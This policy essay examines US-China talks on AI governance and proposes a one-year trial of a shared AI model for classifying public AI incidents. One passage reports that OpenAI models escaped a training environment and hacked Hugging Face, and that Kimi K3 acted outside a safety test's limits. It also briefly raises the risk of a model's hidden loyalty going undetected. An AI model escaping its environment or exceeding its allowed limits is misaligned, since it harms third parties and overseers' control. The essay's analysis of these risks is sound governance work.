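American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In separate accounts published afterwards, the American government criticised China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese government criticised American "restrictions and pressures", according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*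 that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had sent foreign policy experts who wanted looser export controls. China's delegation also included officials from its science and industry ministries, so the two sides' instructions may have mattered more than their expertise.

When Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they stated that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement was clear, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping to it. Washington also gave up little by making it, because the United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022.

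Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed beef sales but does not mention AI. The public instead learned about AI from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on television, as Semafor reported, that the two countries would discuss how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

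The first round of the new dialogue took place in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying it was part of the regular trade consultations. On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments published, in nearly the same words, a commitment to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ only in that the American text says "super intelligence" where the Chinese text says "AI". However, the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

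*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The texts do not mention such an exchange. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

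Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips.

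The clearest written commitments are a sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue and an incident channel. A shared AI would be most useful in the channel, because somebody will have to write, translate and interpret the alerts.

### Whether to share anything at all

Some experts want each country to work on AI safety separately and compare notes. Sheehan (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Sheehan considers trust between the two countries unrealistic and unnecessary, and argues that dialogue should instead make each side more confident that the other understands the risks, because officials who have thought seriously about a danger usually show it in conversation. Sheehan also warns against exchanging safety promises for looser chip controls. Such an exchange may be hard to avoid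 while the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks.

Camp and Bachman suggest official talks on military AI and more unofficial meetings that include engineers. They count eight unofficial or semi-official US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and early 2024, only two of them about the safety of the most advanced models. They also say these meetings have too few technical experts, citing the Chinese researchers Yanzi Xu and Sun Chenghao. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' friendship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

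China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an October discussion in Washington. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

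None of these experts proposes a shared AI system, and Sheehan's argument is a good reason to ask what one would add to ordinary meetings. The main advantage of a shared system would be a common record in both languages, which could stop an argument over what an alert meant. If human translators can produce that record just as well, the two governments don't need the AI.

### Which task to try first

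The candidates differ in what they offer, what they expose and how easily each side can check the results.

| Joint use | Benefit | What each side exposes | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating and aligning technical terms | Small but immediate | Almost nothing | High: both have linguists |
| Forecasting weather and disasters | Modest: both already have good models | Mostly weather observations | Very high: the weather arrives within days |
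| Warning of satellite collisions | Large if it prevents even one | Precise orbits | Low: most near misses would have been harmless anyway |
| Analysing AI incidents | Potentially large | Little if the incidents are public | Fairly high: both can read the reports |
| Testing models jointly | Potentially the largest | Test methods and weaknesses | High if both can repeat the tests |

Weather forecasts are the easiest to check, but neither country has much reason to cheat on them, so success would reveal little about trust. Satellite collision warnings give both countries more reason to cheat and are harder to check. Encryption can hide the orbits, but if the system reports a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision and the satellites miss each other, nobody learns whether the warning was sound.

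Joint testing is probably too ambitious for a first step. Singer thinks the two countries could discuss how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. A test for a dangerous ability can also show how to build that ability. Sheehan would share techniques that help safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Political resistance is also strong. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that even a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

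Aligning terms is a good foundation, and Brookings and Tsinghua University have published parts of a joint glossary of AI terms. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents were collected in April 2024, though, and American policy has changed since.

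The best first task is to analyse public AI incidents using such a glossary. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a training environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has also acted outside the limits of a safety test. The evidence is already public, so the countries would expose little. But each government would have some reason to play down its own companies' failures, so this trial would reveal more than one about the weather.

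### A first year

It is hard to choose a model that both governments would accept. The Pentagon bans Chinese models from its systems, and Chinese authorities have told users to remove Anthropic's (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). An openly documented model from a third country, such as Switzerland's Apertus, would avoid this problem if it were good enough at reading and summarising reports. Each government would run its own copy.

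1. **Months 1–2.** Linguists and engineers from both countries agree on about 50 terms and a five-point scale of seriousness. They freeze one version of the model and confirm that both copies give the same answers.
2. **Months 3–4.** Each country's analysts separately classify 200 past incidents from public reports, recording what the AI did, who suffered and how serious it was. Comparing the results shows how often people agree without the AI.
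3. **Months 5–7.** The model classifies the same incidents and summarises them in both languages. It then repeats the work with the American and Chinese names swapped. Analysts from both countries check its answers against the original reports, and compare its translations with those of human translators.
4. **Months 8–10.** The model processes new public incidents as they happen. Each government has a week to accept an entry or dispute it in writing.
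5. **Month 11.** Each government sends one invented alert through the incident channel without warning. The model translates it, human translators check the result, and the other government replies.
6. **Month 12.** The two governments publish the errors and disputes, then decide whether to continue.

The name swap in the third step would reveal a large national bias but not a small one. If the model made serious errors in 6 of the 200 reports with American names and 10 with Chinese names, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it made errors in 6 and 20 of the same 200 reports, chance would almost certainly not explain the difference.

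Two results together would justify going further. First, the model makes serious errors no more often than human translators, without clearly favouring either country, and saves the translators a substantial amount of time. Second, each government accepts at least nine in ten of the correct entries about its own companies. If a government disputed 40% of the entries about its own companies but only 5% of those about its rival's, its objections would look self-interested, and the other side would have learned this without risking anything important.

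The next step could be to use the model for real alerts about incidents that are not yet public, and then for a few jointly designed safety tests. Even a year of excellent results would not justify letting the model judge missile silos. The temptation to hide an embarrassing report about a technology company is small compared with the temptation to hide a missile, and a hidden loyalty could easily go undetected for a year.
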